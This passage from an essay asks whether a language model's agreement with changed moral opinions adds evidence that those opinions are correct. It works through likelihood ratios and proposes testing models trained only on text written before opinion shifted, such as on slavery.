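The last ratio measures how much evidence the model's agreement adds. If the model learned its opinion from people who had already changed their minds, it would agree with them whether or not they were right, so the ratio would be 1 and the agreement would add no evidence.

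Suppose the arguments and the trend have made someone 70 percent confident that a position is correct. If an independent judge who is right 70 percent of the time agrees, their confidence should rise to 84 percent. If the agreement comes from a model that only repeats what it learned from the public, their confidence should stay at 70 percent. A model whose reasoning slightly affected its opinions might agree with 92 percent of the correct positions that the public has moved towards and 88 percent of the incorrect ones. Its agreement would raise their confidence only to 71 percent.

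Agreement among many models wouldn't help much either, because they learn from overlapping text. To use Huemer's comparison with science, ten textbooks that repeat one measurement of the Earth's age provide only one measurement.

A model trained only on text from before a change in opinion would be more independent of that change. Researchers could ask it to reason about slavery, for example, and see whether it moved towards the view that later generations adopted. They would also need to test it on issues where opinion later became less liberal, to rule out a general liberal lean. But opponents of slavery were writing long before abolition, so the model could have borrowed their arguments. A positive result would also fit moral argument theory, whether or not there are moral truths. A model could contribute more by producing a new argument, because people can assess an argument without trusting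 its source.
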